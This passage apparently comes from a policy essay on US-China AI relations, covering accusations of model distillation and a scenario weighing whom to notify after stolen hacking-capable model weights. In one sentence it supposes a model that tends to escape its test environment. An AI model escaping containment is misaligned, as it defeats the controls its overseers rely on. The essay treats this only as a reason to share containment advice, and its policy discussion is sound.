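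The charge of double standards has some force, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal. But many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that let others build on them, while the American companies' terms forbid using their models to train competitors. The ministry's position is also somewhat inconsistent. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from the American research centre CSET, notes that the ministry had already denied in July that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while insisting that the practice was widespread in both countries.

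Publicity can also weaken the rule the accuser wants to enforce. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations shows other states how common violations are and how threatening the violator has become, so governments that understand this expose them selectively. Their evidence comes from nuclear weapons, where the rules are much clearer than for distillation. Still, a developer elsewhere that read about six successful companies copying American models might conclude it should do the same.

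Despite the accusation, Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up their channel for AI incidents. Accusing companies may have been easier than accusing a ministry, because it allowed both leaders to keep talking.

### One theft, two thieves

Suppose an American developer discovers that somebody has used a cloud administrator's stolen login to copy the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. The developer has cancelled the login and recorded the intruder's server address and a signature of the intruder's software. The best way to handle disclosure depends partly on who has the copy.

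| Who might be told | A criminal group has the weights | A group linked to the Chinese state has them |
|---|---|---|
| American competitors | Yes, the same day | Yes, the same day, through a channel the intruder is unlikely to be reading |
| Washington | Yes, the same day | Yes, at once, and before any public statement |
| Beijing | Yes, from Washington, within a few days | No warning; perhaps a complaint later |
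| Chinese developers | Yes, the indicators, through a public notice | No private warning; they can read the public notice |

Whether the thief is a state or a company, American competitors need to know the method and the indicators of compromise, because the thief may attack them next. A state-backed group is more likely to target the whole industry and may already have access to a competitor's email, so the breached developer should warn competitors by phone or in person.

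The US government's options depend on who stole the weights. If criminals have them, the FBI and its foreign partners can look for the criminals' servers and try to seize them before the weights are sold. If the thief works for China, the government has to judge whether the theft is ordinary spying or part of something larger, and decide how to respond. The developer lacks the intelligence reports and the authority to make those decisions.

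Beijing's position changes most, because criminals could use the model against Chinese banks and hospitals. That makes China a potential victim, and its police might help. Although Hendrycks and colleagues write a lot about sabotage, they think rival powers share an interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The incident channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would also cover this theft, and Washington could use it to warn China what attacks to expect without helping Chinese intelligence find the stolen copy. Delaying the warning by a few days would give the FBI a chance to seize the servers first.

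If a group linked to the Chinese state stole the weights, warning the Chinese government would mainly reveal that the developer had noticed the theft. The US government might still complain, privately or publicly, once investigators were confident about who was responsible and the intruder was out of the network. The one good reason to tell the Chinese government more is safety. If the developer knew that the model tended to escape from its test environment, explaining how to contain it could protect people in both countries, even though it would also help the thief use the model.

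Chinese developers may need the indicators to protect their own models from the criminal gang, and a Chinese model in the gang's hands could also harm Americans. A public notice would reach these developers without the legal trouble of a private message. In the second version, where the group works for China's government, one of the Chinese developers might be about to receive the stolen weights, and the American developer could not tell which. The others would lose little by waiting for the public notice, since the group would have less reason to break into them.

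During the first few days, the developer probably won't know who was behind the breach. Even if it identifies the attacker correctly, it may not know who will get the stolen material. Security researchers have linked the Chinese hacking group APT41 to both state espionage and theft for its own profit, so material taken in an apparently criminal theft might end up in a government laboratory.

The developer should tell its American competitors and the US government about the theft whether the thieves are criminals or Chinese spies, so it does not need to identify them first. The US government can delay warning the Chinese government while it investigates, but if the thieves are criminals, each day of delay leaves Chinese hospitals unprepared. If officials still could not identify the thieves after about a week, they could publish a short notice describing the attacks to expect. The notice would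 help Chinese defenders, and a Chinese spy would learn little from it except that someone had discovered the theft.
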